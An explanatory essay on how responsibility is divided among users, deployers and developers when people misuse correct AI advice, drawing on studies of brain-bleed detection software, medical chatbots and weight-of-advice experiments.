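# Apportioning responsibility when humans misuse correct AI advice

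## The problem and its terms

AI systems now advise people who make the final decision. For example, software marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan, and a radiologist decides what goes into the report. Sometimes the advice is correct and the person still decides badly, because they ignore it, misread it, follow it only partly, or apply it to a question it did not answer. If someone is harmed as a result, the person who decided, the organisation that deployed the system and the company that built it may each have to answer for it. Psychologists who study advice, engineers who study how people work with machines, moral philosophers and lawyers have all worked on parts of this problem, but they do not always use the same terms.

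### A missed bleed

A patient arrives at an emergency department with the signs of a stroke. Most strokes come from a clot that blocks an artery, and a drug that dissolves clots can save brain tissue if the patient gets it early. Other strokes come from bleeding, which the drug makes worse, so doctors scan the head first. Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), a condensed version of the American stroke guideline for use on the ward, lists a bleed on the scan as an absolute contraindication, which means doctors should not give the drug at all.

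An AI system examines this patient's scan and flags a suspected bleed. The radiologist sees the flag, looks at the images and reports no bleeding. The treating doctor reads the report and gives the drug. There was a bleed, and the patient survives with permanent brain damage.

The patient is invented, but the situation is plausible. Researchers from Penn State, Brown University and Seton Hall put a very similar case to 282 mock jurors, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reported in March 2026, and mock jurors in an earlier experiment judged the radiologist more harshly when an AI had found the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bleeds that software catches and people miss do occur. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison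 of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products over 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital where two radiologists had read every scan in turn. At least one product detected eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. (The hospital was not using the software at the time, so nobody there had overridden a flag.)

### What the flag was worth

Even when the AI was right about a scan, whether the radiologist was at fault depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900.

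| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| AI does not flag the scan | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Read by column, the table shows that the AI does well, catching 90% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and leaving 90% of the healthy scans unflagged (its specificity). But the radiologist knows only a scan's row, which is whether the AI flagged it. Half of the flagged scans are healthy, and 10 of the 820 unflagged scans, about 1.2%, contain a bleed. A flag therefore raises the chance of a bleed only from 10% to 50%. Healthy scans outnumber bleeds nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces as many flags as catching 90% of the bleeds.

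Real products vary considerably, but these figures are not unfair to them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%, both somewhat better than the invented AI's. But bleeds can be rarer than one in ten. In Stockholm, 4.5% of scans showed one, and at that rate an AI with the pooled accuracy would still raise slightly more false flags than true ones. Two of the three products there did about that well, with 51% and 54% of their flags correct, while the third, made by Aidoc, reached 80%.

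Results were worse in a Danish emergency department. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) checked 844 consecutive scans, 63 of which showed a bleed. The software flagged 55 of the bleeds and missed 8, but it also raised 203 false flags, so only about one flag in five was right. The study tested version 1.0 of the software. Studies of version 3.0 report far fewer false flags, so this figure is a poor guide to how accurate the product's flags are now.

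Now suppose that the radiologist, working alone, misses 10% of bleeds and wrongly reports a bleed on 1% of healthy scans, and that these errors are independent of the AI's. Among the 180 flagged scans, the radiologist will see no bleed on 9 of the 90 that have one and on about 89 of the 90 that do not. That makes 98 overrides, of which 89 are right. A radiologist who always followed the flag would have caught the other nine bleeds but turned 89 correct reports into wrong ones, and some of those 89 patients would have gone without a drug they needed. Someone who hears about only one of the nine missed bleeds, however, will naturally think that the radiologist should have followed the AI.

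This does not clear the radiologist of blame either. Without any AI, a scan that looks clear to this radiologist hides a bleed about 1.1% of the time. When the AI has flagged the scan, the figure is about 9%, which is a high risk when the next step is a drug that a bleed rules out. That risk might well call for a slower second look, a colleague's opinion or another scan. Whether the radiologist was careless depends on whether they did something like this and on how much it would have delayed treatment for a patient who may have had a clot, and the fact that the AI was right doesn't settle either question.

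It is also too simple to assume that the two sets of errors are unrelated, because faint bleeds are hard for radiologists and software alike. The counts that Järlevi and colleagues give allow a rough check. On-call radiologists, usually trainees, read the scans first and missed 24 bleeds. One of the weaker products caught 3 of those 24 and raised 94 false flags across all the scans. If the first readers had seen its flags and kept every "no bleed" report, only 3 or 4% of those overrides would have been mistakes. Aidoc's product caught 17 of the 24 and raised 39 false flags, so at least 30% of overrides would have been mistakes. The same behavior could therefore be sensible in one hospital and reckless in another, so it matters a great deal whether anyone had told the radiologist which kind of product they were using.

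### Three senses of "correct advice"

Advice can be correct in the sense that it was right in the case at hand, as when an AI flags a bleed and there is one. It can also be correct in the sense that the information available at the time supported it. And people sometimes call advice correct because following it led to a good result. In easy cases advice is correct in all three senses, but it can fail any one of them and still meet the other two.

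An AI might mark a harmless calcification on a scan that also has a small bleed somewhere else. The flag is then right by luck, but badly founded. Test results may not reveal such luck. Antulov and colleagues counted a scan as flagged if the software had marked any image in it, and calcifications were among the most common causes of false flags in their sample. Advice can also be well founded but wrong, as the second row of the table shows. When the AI leaves a scan unflagged, the implied advice that it shows no bleed is well founded because it is right for 810 of 820 such scans, but it is wrong for the other ten.

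Advice can be correct and well founded and still be followed by a bad outcome. Suppose that the AI correctly flags a bleed on good evidence, the radiologist agrees, and the doctors withhold the drug, but the patient dies of the bleeding anyway. Wrong advice can also help the patient. Suppose that the AI mistakes a thickened membrane for blood, and the doctors order a further scan to be safe, which shows an early tumour that nobody was looking for.

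From here on, *correct advice* without further qualification means advice that was right in the case at hand. People use the term this way after an accident, but nobody can tell whether advice was correct in this sense until the facts are in. At the workstation, the radiologist could judge only whether the flag was well founded, using the AI's track record and the images. The radiologist's decision can likewise be well founded and still wrong. Concluding that rejecting the advice was careless because the advice was correct confuses being right with being well founded.

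It can also be unclear what the advice was. The software in the Danish study returned images labeled "suspected hemorrhage". A radiologist can read that label as a claim that there is a bleed or as a prompt to look hard at this spot. If it is read as a claim, the radiologist in the opening case rejected correct advice. If it is read as a prompt, a radiologist who did look hard followed the advice and then misread the image, which is a failure of eyesight or training and has little to do with attitudes to machines.

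### The parties and their responsibilities

In the brain-scan case, the radiologist is both the *user* and the *decision-maker*, the person with the final say on the report. Experimenters who study advice call this person the "judge". The AI is the *advisor*, which recommends but does not decide. A final decision that departs from the advice is an *override*. The *developer* builds the system and the *deployer* puts it into use. The patient is the *affected third party*, who neither chose the AI nor saw its flag. Other people may also be involved, such as the treating doctor here, who relied on the radiologist's report and perhaps never knew that the AI had disagreed with it.

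*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) describes a real arrangement of this kind. Avicenna.ai developed the bleed detector, a national practice of remote radiologists deployed it, and the radiologist made the final interpretation in each case. Of the 65 radiologists who answered the survey, 2 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. These are reported attitudes, not observed behaviour, but they suggest that some radiologists are in the uncomfortable position of having the final say while fearing to override advice they may not trust.

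Each party controls something the others do not. The radiologist decides how carefully to look and what to write. The deployer picks the product, fits it into the workflow and decides how much time there is for a second look. Several radiologists in the survey complained that the AI's output sometimes arrived late or was missing when they dictated their report, a problem they could not fix by taking more care. The developer trains the system and usually chooses how much evidence triggers a flag. All three products in the Stockholm comparison ran at the vendor's default setting. Designers of warning systems tend to set this threshold low, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), because they assume that a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. The result is a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding the alarm. So a developer that lowers the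 threshold to miss fewer bleeds can also make radiologists less likely to believe the software.

Dividing responsibility among these parties means something different depending on the kind of responsibility:

- *Causal responsibility* for an outcome is having contributed to it.
- *Moral responsibility*, in the sense that matters here, is deserving blame for it.
- *Legal responsibility* is having to pay or answer for it in law.

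The party that causes a harm need not be the one that deserves blame or the one that has to pay. The treating doctor contributed to the brain damage as directly as anyone, by giving the drug, but deserves little blame for trusting a report that ruled out bleeding. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if none of its managers did anything wrong.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The word "misuse" can mislead anyone who reads further in this field. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), which gave researchers much of their vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley used it only for relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. A radiologist who stops looking properly at unflagged scans is misusing the AI in this sense, and 4 of the 65 radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed said they tended to look less thoroughly after a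 negative result. Parasuraman and Riley called neglecting automation or using it too little *disuse*, and their definition covers a radiologist who has stopped heeding the flags and misses a bleed as a result.

The terms are still current. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention the "misuse and disuse" of AI in their opening paragraph, though for single decisions they prefer another pair: *over-reliance* is accepting incorrect advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. That pair is more exact, because disuse describes how someone treats a tool in general and under-reliance describes what they did with one piece of advice. A radiologist who ignores every flag in the table disuses the AI 180 times but under-relies on it only 90 times, since the other 90 flags were false. (How to measure reliance across many decisions is a separate and contested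 matter.)

Below, *misuse* means any way in which a person turns correct advice into a worse decision. This sense is wider than the 1997 paper's, and includes both under-reliance and stretching correct advice too far, as when a doctor takes an accurate "no bleed" to mean that nothing at all is wrong with the brain. It is narrower in one respect, because it excludes accepting a false flag, which is over-reliance on incorrect advice. Where "misuse" has the older meaning, it is labelled the human-factors sense, after the field that studies how people work with machines.

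Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the automation. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse (in their sense) and disuse. They also traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because nobody considered how rare the hazard is when setting the alarm's threshold. On that account, a radiologist who has learned to dismiss flags may be doing so because of an earlier decision, either the developer's choice of threshold or the hospital's choice of product.

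## How correct advice ends in a wrong decision

Suppose that a man has a severe headache because he is bleeding around the brain. The pain came on suddenly, his neck is stiff, and he should go to hospital at once. He asks a chatbot what to do, and things can go wrong in several ways:

1. He leaves out that the pain came on suddenly, and the chatbot suggests painkillers and a dark room.
2. The chatbot names migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain as possible causes, and he settles on migraine.
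3. The chatbot tells him to go to hospital. He understands this, thinks it overcautious and goes to bed.
4. He takes the warning half seriously and books a doctor's appointment for the next morning.
5. A chatbot once gave him good advice about a migraine, which was to rest and take painkillers, and he follows it again for this headache.
6. He goes to hospital at once and the doctors treat the bleed, but he suffers lasting brain damage anyway.

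In the first version he never receives the correct advice, so he can hardly misuse it, and in the last he uses it well. The other four are misuse as defined above. All six can look alike afterwards, because each involves a capable AI and a harmed patient. Whoever divides up the responsibility has to find out which version happened, since the party best placed to prevent the harm is not always the same.

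### Where the right answer gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much correct advice is lost when ordinary people consult a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). They used ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. For each one, three doctors agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

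The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, imagined being the patient in one or two of these scenarios. They chose an action and named every condition they thought relevant. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers, and an answer counted as right if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

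| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share fell from 94.9% to 68.6% when participants asked the questions. This means about 26 percentage points were lost before participants had any correct advice to use, and at least another 34 were lost afterwards. With Command R+, fewer than 18 points were lost before the advice and more than 38 after it, while with Llama 3 the two losses may have been about equal. If anything, these figures understate the later loss, because some participants will have thought of a relevant condition without the chatbot's help.

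The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so the chatbots were worse than a search engine for this purpose.

The models' advice on what to do was weaker. On their own, they chose the right one of the five actions 56.3% of the time. Participants chose it about 43% of the time, with or without a chatbot. A participant who chose the wrong action may have followed wrong advice, so the named conditions are better evidence of what happens to correct advice.

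### Facts the model never had

The chatbot may share responsibility for the early loss, even though the participants had the whole scenario in front of them. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. One user with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the user brought up more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

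But some of the loss had other causes. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for a list of conditions. Participants asked whatever they liked, and several asked mostly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot focused its answer on a term from the user's message that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia".

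Two participants given the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other that this might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

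A patient who does not know that sudden onset matters has little reason to mention it. A doctor would ask, and so could a chatbot. The developer could therefore have prevented this error most easily, even though the user had the missing fact. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) similarly argues that the model had the knowledge to ask and lacked only the objective of asking.

Newer models still tend to give advice before gathering information. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models in July 2026 on four scripted patients whose opening messages were short and vague ("leg sore maybe pulled it"). In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, although many of the replies also asked good ones. Adding a general instruction to ask first reduced the number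 of such replies from 9 to zero.

Even with the instruction, the models did not always ask the right question. One scripted patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin shot. Only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply when given the instruction, and none did without it. This was a small demonstration, with one run per case and no real patients, but it suggests that telling models to ask questions solves only part of the problem.

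People seem to like being asked for context before a chatbot answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that did this, and participants in a blinded comparison rated it more helpful than an ordinary one. The ratings can't show whether participants went on to make better decisions.

### A right answer among wrong ones

Even when the chatbot had named a relevant condition, participants included one in their final answer at most about half the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, whose lab ran the study, as saying that the AI has the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". That is true, but the advice was worse than his remark suggests. In conversation, the models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list.

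Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. "Ignoring good advice" is therefore a poor description of what they did. A layperson who reads "migraine, tension headache or a bleed" has little to check it against, unlike the radiologist in the earlier case, who could check the flag against the scan.

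Participants would have scored far better, about 69%, by copying down everything the chatbot suggested, because they were asked for all relevant conditions and lost no marks for wrong ones. Outside an experiment this strategy would be less attractive, since taking every suggestion seriously may lead to needless worry and tests. The participants were also only imagining an illness, for a fee of £2.25. Someone who was really ill might read the answers more carefully, or less carefully if they were frightened.

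The developer was again best placed to prevent the error, since it could have reduced the number of wrong suggestions or made the dangerous possibility stand out. But a developer might not have noticed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam-style medical questions matched to scenarios where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A company that tested its chatbot only in these ways would have badly overestimated how much it helped people. It would have needed to test with real users, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

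Their data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Better models should make fewer wrong suggestions, making the right one easier to pick out. They may also ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would carry over to real users, and the newer experiments described here do not settle it. Hua and colleagues used scripts and simulated patients. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to six newer models, which chose an acceptable level of urgency about 80% of the time. Neither study required members of the public to get the right answer from a model or act on it.

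### Experts who keep their own answer

In an early trial, GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. This was somewhat surprising, because doctors know which facts matter and can judge a suggestion on its merits, so they ought to avoid both of these problems. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, with or without GPT-4. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps they would take. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within the range of chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

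The researchers' explanation is that a model's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. They had refined their prompt over several rounds, while most of the doctors had little experience with chatbots. If they are right, many doctors never got GPT-4's best advice. Doctors may instead have received that advice and preferred their own diagnosis, and we can't tell from the scores alone which happened. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because GPT-4 went through the six cases only three times. The model is long out of date, and the trial now matters mainly as an early sign that giving experts a better advisor does not necessarily improve their decisions.

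Access to an LLM can improve diagnosis, though. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Students with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got it right and none of the others did. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so they can be compared only loosely. But a student who has no idea what is wrong has no competing diagnosis to weigh against the model's, while the doctors in the other trial were already scoring 74% on their own. Correct advice may be easiest to use for people who can describe the problem but don't know enough to have a firm opinion about it.

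More direct evidence of rejection comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of an AI tool that Penda used to check its clinicians' work. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, whose model the second version used. With the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. When Penda's quality team audited 100 visits, it gave 85 of the AI's responses at least four points out of five and found none unsafe. Yet in many cases the clinician had not acted on correct, usable feedback.

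Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to open and acknowledge a red alert before they could continue. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without AI. The effect was larger after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Because the study compared the new version with no tool, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the redesign.

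A competent person might reject advice that they understand and could easily follow because it comes too late. During development, Penda at first considered running the check when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Someone who read only the records would see a clinician overriding a correct warning, when much of the trouble was that the warning came a few minutes too late. The remote radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed also complained about late output.

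The clinician could most easily have prevented the error in any single visit, but Penda was better placed to prevent errors across thousands of visits because it could change the timing of the advice for everyone at once. When assigning blame, a pattern of rejected advice is therefore evidence about the deployer in a way that a single rejection is not. The rejections were not necessarily all mistakes, just as not every override was a mistake in the brain-scan example.

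### Half-measures

People often move only part of the way towards advice, and for estimates this can be sensible. Suppose an engineer thinks a beam should be 20 centimetres deep, and an AI correctly recommends 30. Settling on 25 halves the error. But if the beam will fail at any depth under 28, the compromise is no safer than the original plan, though it may feel safer because the engineer has taken advice.

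Following correct advice only in part is sometimes worse than following it fully or ignoring it. For example, an AI correctly advises a doctor to switch a patient from one blood thinner to another. The doctor starts the new drug immediately but delays stopping the old one. The patient now takes both drugs, which neither the advice nor the original prescription called for, and bleeds.

In both examples, the decision-maker was in the best position to prevent the error. The engineer could have asked what happens at 25 centimetres, and the doctor could see the whole prescription. I would be less sure of this if the AI had listed "start the new drug" and "stop the old drug" as separate suggestions, each with its own button to accept or decline. In that case, the developer would have made it easy to accept half of a recommendation that was safe only as a whole.

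### Right advice for a different question

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. Bromide is toxic in such quantities, and the level in his blood was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital.

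The man said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors thought this was probably about another use, such as cleaning. If so, he took a statement that was true of cleaning products and applied it to food. But his doctors never saw the conversation, so ChatGPT may instead have given him wrong advice about his diet. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

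On the charitable reading, the man could have prevented the error by asking whether sodium bromide was safe to eat. The developer could also have prevented it by training the model to ask what the substitute was for, and it had the advantage of knowing that people often ask chatbots questions without saying why. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That is a weak answer here, because a healthy man experimenting with his diet may not think he is treating a condition, and a general warning would not have told him that this particular swap was poisonous.

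More recent chatbots often state the conditions on their advice, but users still have to check whether those conditions apply to them. Hua and colleagues quote a reply that ChatGPT gave in July 2026 to someone who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply opened with general information and tips on fluids and bland food. It then advised urgent care in certain circumstances, including any "significant underlying medical conditions", and asked about the user's health only at the end. A diabetic patient who read the whole reply would know to see a doctor, but one who felt too ill to read past the tips, or who did not think of diabetes as relevant, would treat a possible emergency at home with fluids and bland food.

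Advice of this kind also makes it harder to judge whether the AI was right. In the four emergencies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined closely, 60% of the models' free-form answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A scorer who looks only at the main recommendation may mark such an answer wrong, while a developer could point out that it told the patient when to go to hospital. That defence is weak if the patient could not have known how to do the check.

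### Advice followed without benefit

In the last version of the headache case, nobody who gave or took the advice could have prevented the harm. The man did what he should have done, and the remaining questions are about the bleed and the treatment. Most advice concerns less dramatic matters, where it is harder to tell whether following it helped.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also given the control group tips about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they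 had followed its advice. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no measurable difference between the groups. Within both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this may only mean that those who were ready to change something in their lives were also more willing to take advice.

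These results do not show that the advice was bad, or that correct advice fails to help. The researchers checked whether the advice was safe, and removed the few messages that an automated filter flagged as harmful, but they did not check whether it was right for each person. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who did not. Two or three weeks is a short time for career advice to help. The figures for following advice are also self-reported.

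In Nairobi, too, clinicians with the AI made fewer errors, but their patients were not measurably more likely to feel better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most patients in both groups were recovering anyway, so better decisions could not have raised the share who felt better by much.

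An individual user cannot know how those weeks would have gone without the advice, but a developer or deployer can compare groups of users, as these researchers did, and find out whether sensible-looking advice actually helps.

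## How much weight people give to advice from people and algorithms

Some people in the cases above, such as the Nairobi clinicians who did not act on usable feedback, understood correct advice but still gave it too little weight. Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far people shift their judgments towards advice, and most of their experiments find that people shift less than they should. Other experiments compare advice from people with advice from algorithms. Their findings seem contradictory, because people avoid algorithms in some experiments and prefer them in others.

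### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers usually trace the method to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the "judge", first estimates something alone, such as the weight of a man in a photograph. The participant then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first. Some experimenters pay a bonus for accuracy. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

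weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of someone who first says 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. This person moved 5 of a possible 13, so they gave the advice a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. The weight is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they copy it. The engineer who compromised on a 25-centimetre beam gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.5.

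Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph and gave them advice of 163 pounds. He weighed 164. Someone who moved from 150 to 155 after seeing the advice would have cut their error from 14 pounds to 9, while copying the advice would have cut it to 1.

The formula has some awkward cases. If the advice matches the first estimate, the weight is undefined, although the agreement may well make the participant more confident. The weight is negative if the participant moves away from the advice, and above 1 if they overshoot it. Logg and colleagues, like many others, reset such values to 0 or 1. The weight also measures only movement, so a high weight is a mistake when the advice is wrong. (Some people accept a machine's output without checking it at all, which is a separate problem.)

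### How far people usually move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 separate samples, with a total of 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39. The weight depended mostly on how the experimenter had described the advisor. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a poor advisor, 37% when it was neutral, such as "another participant", and 48% when it suggested a good advisor, such as an expert.

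Age, gender and living in an individualist country made no detectable difference, although very few samples were of children or people over 65. The type of question did matter when the advisor was described neutrally, with people moving 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one right answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on forecasts and matters of opinion.

It is less clear whether people give more weight to advice that is actually accurate. Bailey and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the weight when they analyzed it alone, but they left it out of their combined analysis because they could classify only 35% of the results by accuracy. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that only perceived accuracy has an effect of its own. The conclusion is still plausible, because participants who don't know the answer often have little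 besides the advisor's description to judge the advice by. If it is right, people will tend to discount correct advice from an advisor with a poor reputation and accept wrong advice from an impressive one.

The true average may be lower than 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights are missing from the published literature.

### The best weight

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose that the judge's own estimates and the advisor's are both unbiased, which means that their errors average out to zero. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Write σ(own) and σ(advice) for the spread (standard deviation) of each set of errors. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the advisor's.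 Because the errors are independent, their variances simply add:

error variance = (1 − w)² σ²(own) + w² σ²(advice)

As w rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −2(1 − w) σ²(own) + 2w σ²(advice) = 0. Solving for w gives

w = σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(advice))

If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, the benchmark Bailey and colleagues use. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the advisor's have one of 10, the best weight is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8.

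| Weight given to the advice | Error variance | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring it) | 400 | 20.0 |
| 0.39 (the average in experiments) | 164 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 (the best weight) | 80 | 8.9 |
| 1 (copying it) | 100 | 10.0 |

With an advisor this good, copying the advice works better than the usual compromise. Although the judge's own estimate is much less accurate, it deserves some weight because its errors partly cancel the advisor's. A judge who moves only 39% of the way toward the advice still does far better than one who ignores it, and gets about three-quarters of the possible reduction in variance.

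The formula also gives the advisor accuracy at which a given weight is best. A weight of 0.39 is best when the advisor's errors are about 25% larger than the judge's own. Advisors who sound good, such as those described as experts, get an average weight of 0.48, which is best when the advisor is slightly less accurate than the judge. That is hard to justify for an expert, and it is a clear case of *egocentric discounting*, which means giving advice less weight, relative to one's own opinion, than its accuracy warrants. The average weight of 0.32 for advisors who sound poor may be justified, because it is best when the advisor's errors are about one and a half times as large as the judge's.

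The formula requires two numbers, and people often have neither. A hospital can tell a radiologist how often an AI's flags are false, but the radiologist can learn how often they miss bleeds themselves only if someone checks their reports afterwards. If nobody does, the hospital is partly responsible when the radiologist gives the AI's advice the wrong weight.

### What the average hides

Few people move 39% of the way toward the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu re-examined data from three sets of experiments, and in each one the weights clustered in three places. Some participants kept their first estimate, some copied the advice, and the rest chose a value in between.

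An average weight of 0.39 could come from 100 people of whom 40 decline the advice, 18 copy it and 42 move halfway towards it. If their errors have the spreads used above, and if the choice to decline is unrelated to who is right, their average error variance is about 230, and about 70% of that comes from the 40 people who declined. If all 100 had moved 39% of the way, the average weight would have been the same, but the error variance would have been 164.

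Himmelstein and Budescu divide taking advice into two steps. People first decide whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move toward the advice. People can make different mistakes at each step. In one dataset, participants estimated distances between European capitals. They often declined advice that was close to their own estimate, which usually makes little difference to accuracy. The egocentric discounting in that experiment came mainly from the second step, where people who compromised moved too little toward the advice.

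We can therefore infer little from an average about any one person who rejected correct advice. Someone recorded as rejecting advice may also have partly accepted it. In the brain-scan example, about 1.1% of scans that looked clear to the radiologist contained a bleed, compared with 9% of those the AI had flagged. A radiologist who moves their estimate 39% of the way from 1.1% to 9% ends at about 4%. If they order another scan only when the risk is at least 5%, they will order none. Their report will then look exactly like that of a colleague who never considered the flag, even though the two may deserve different amounts of blame.

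### Why people hold back

One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the advisor's number. This fits experiments, cited by Bailey and colleagues, in which people took more advice on difficult questions and on subjects they said they knew little about, presumably because they had fewer reasons for their own estimates.

But people favour themselves over others even before they have reasons for their estimates. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus for ranking a US state by its number of airline passengers. Of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves, 66% picked the algorithm, compared with 88% of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant. They all chose before making an estimate or seeing any facts about the state, so those who chose themselves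 could not have been relying on reasons only they knew.

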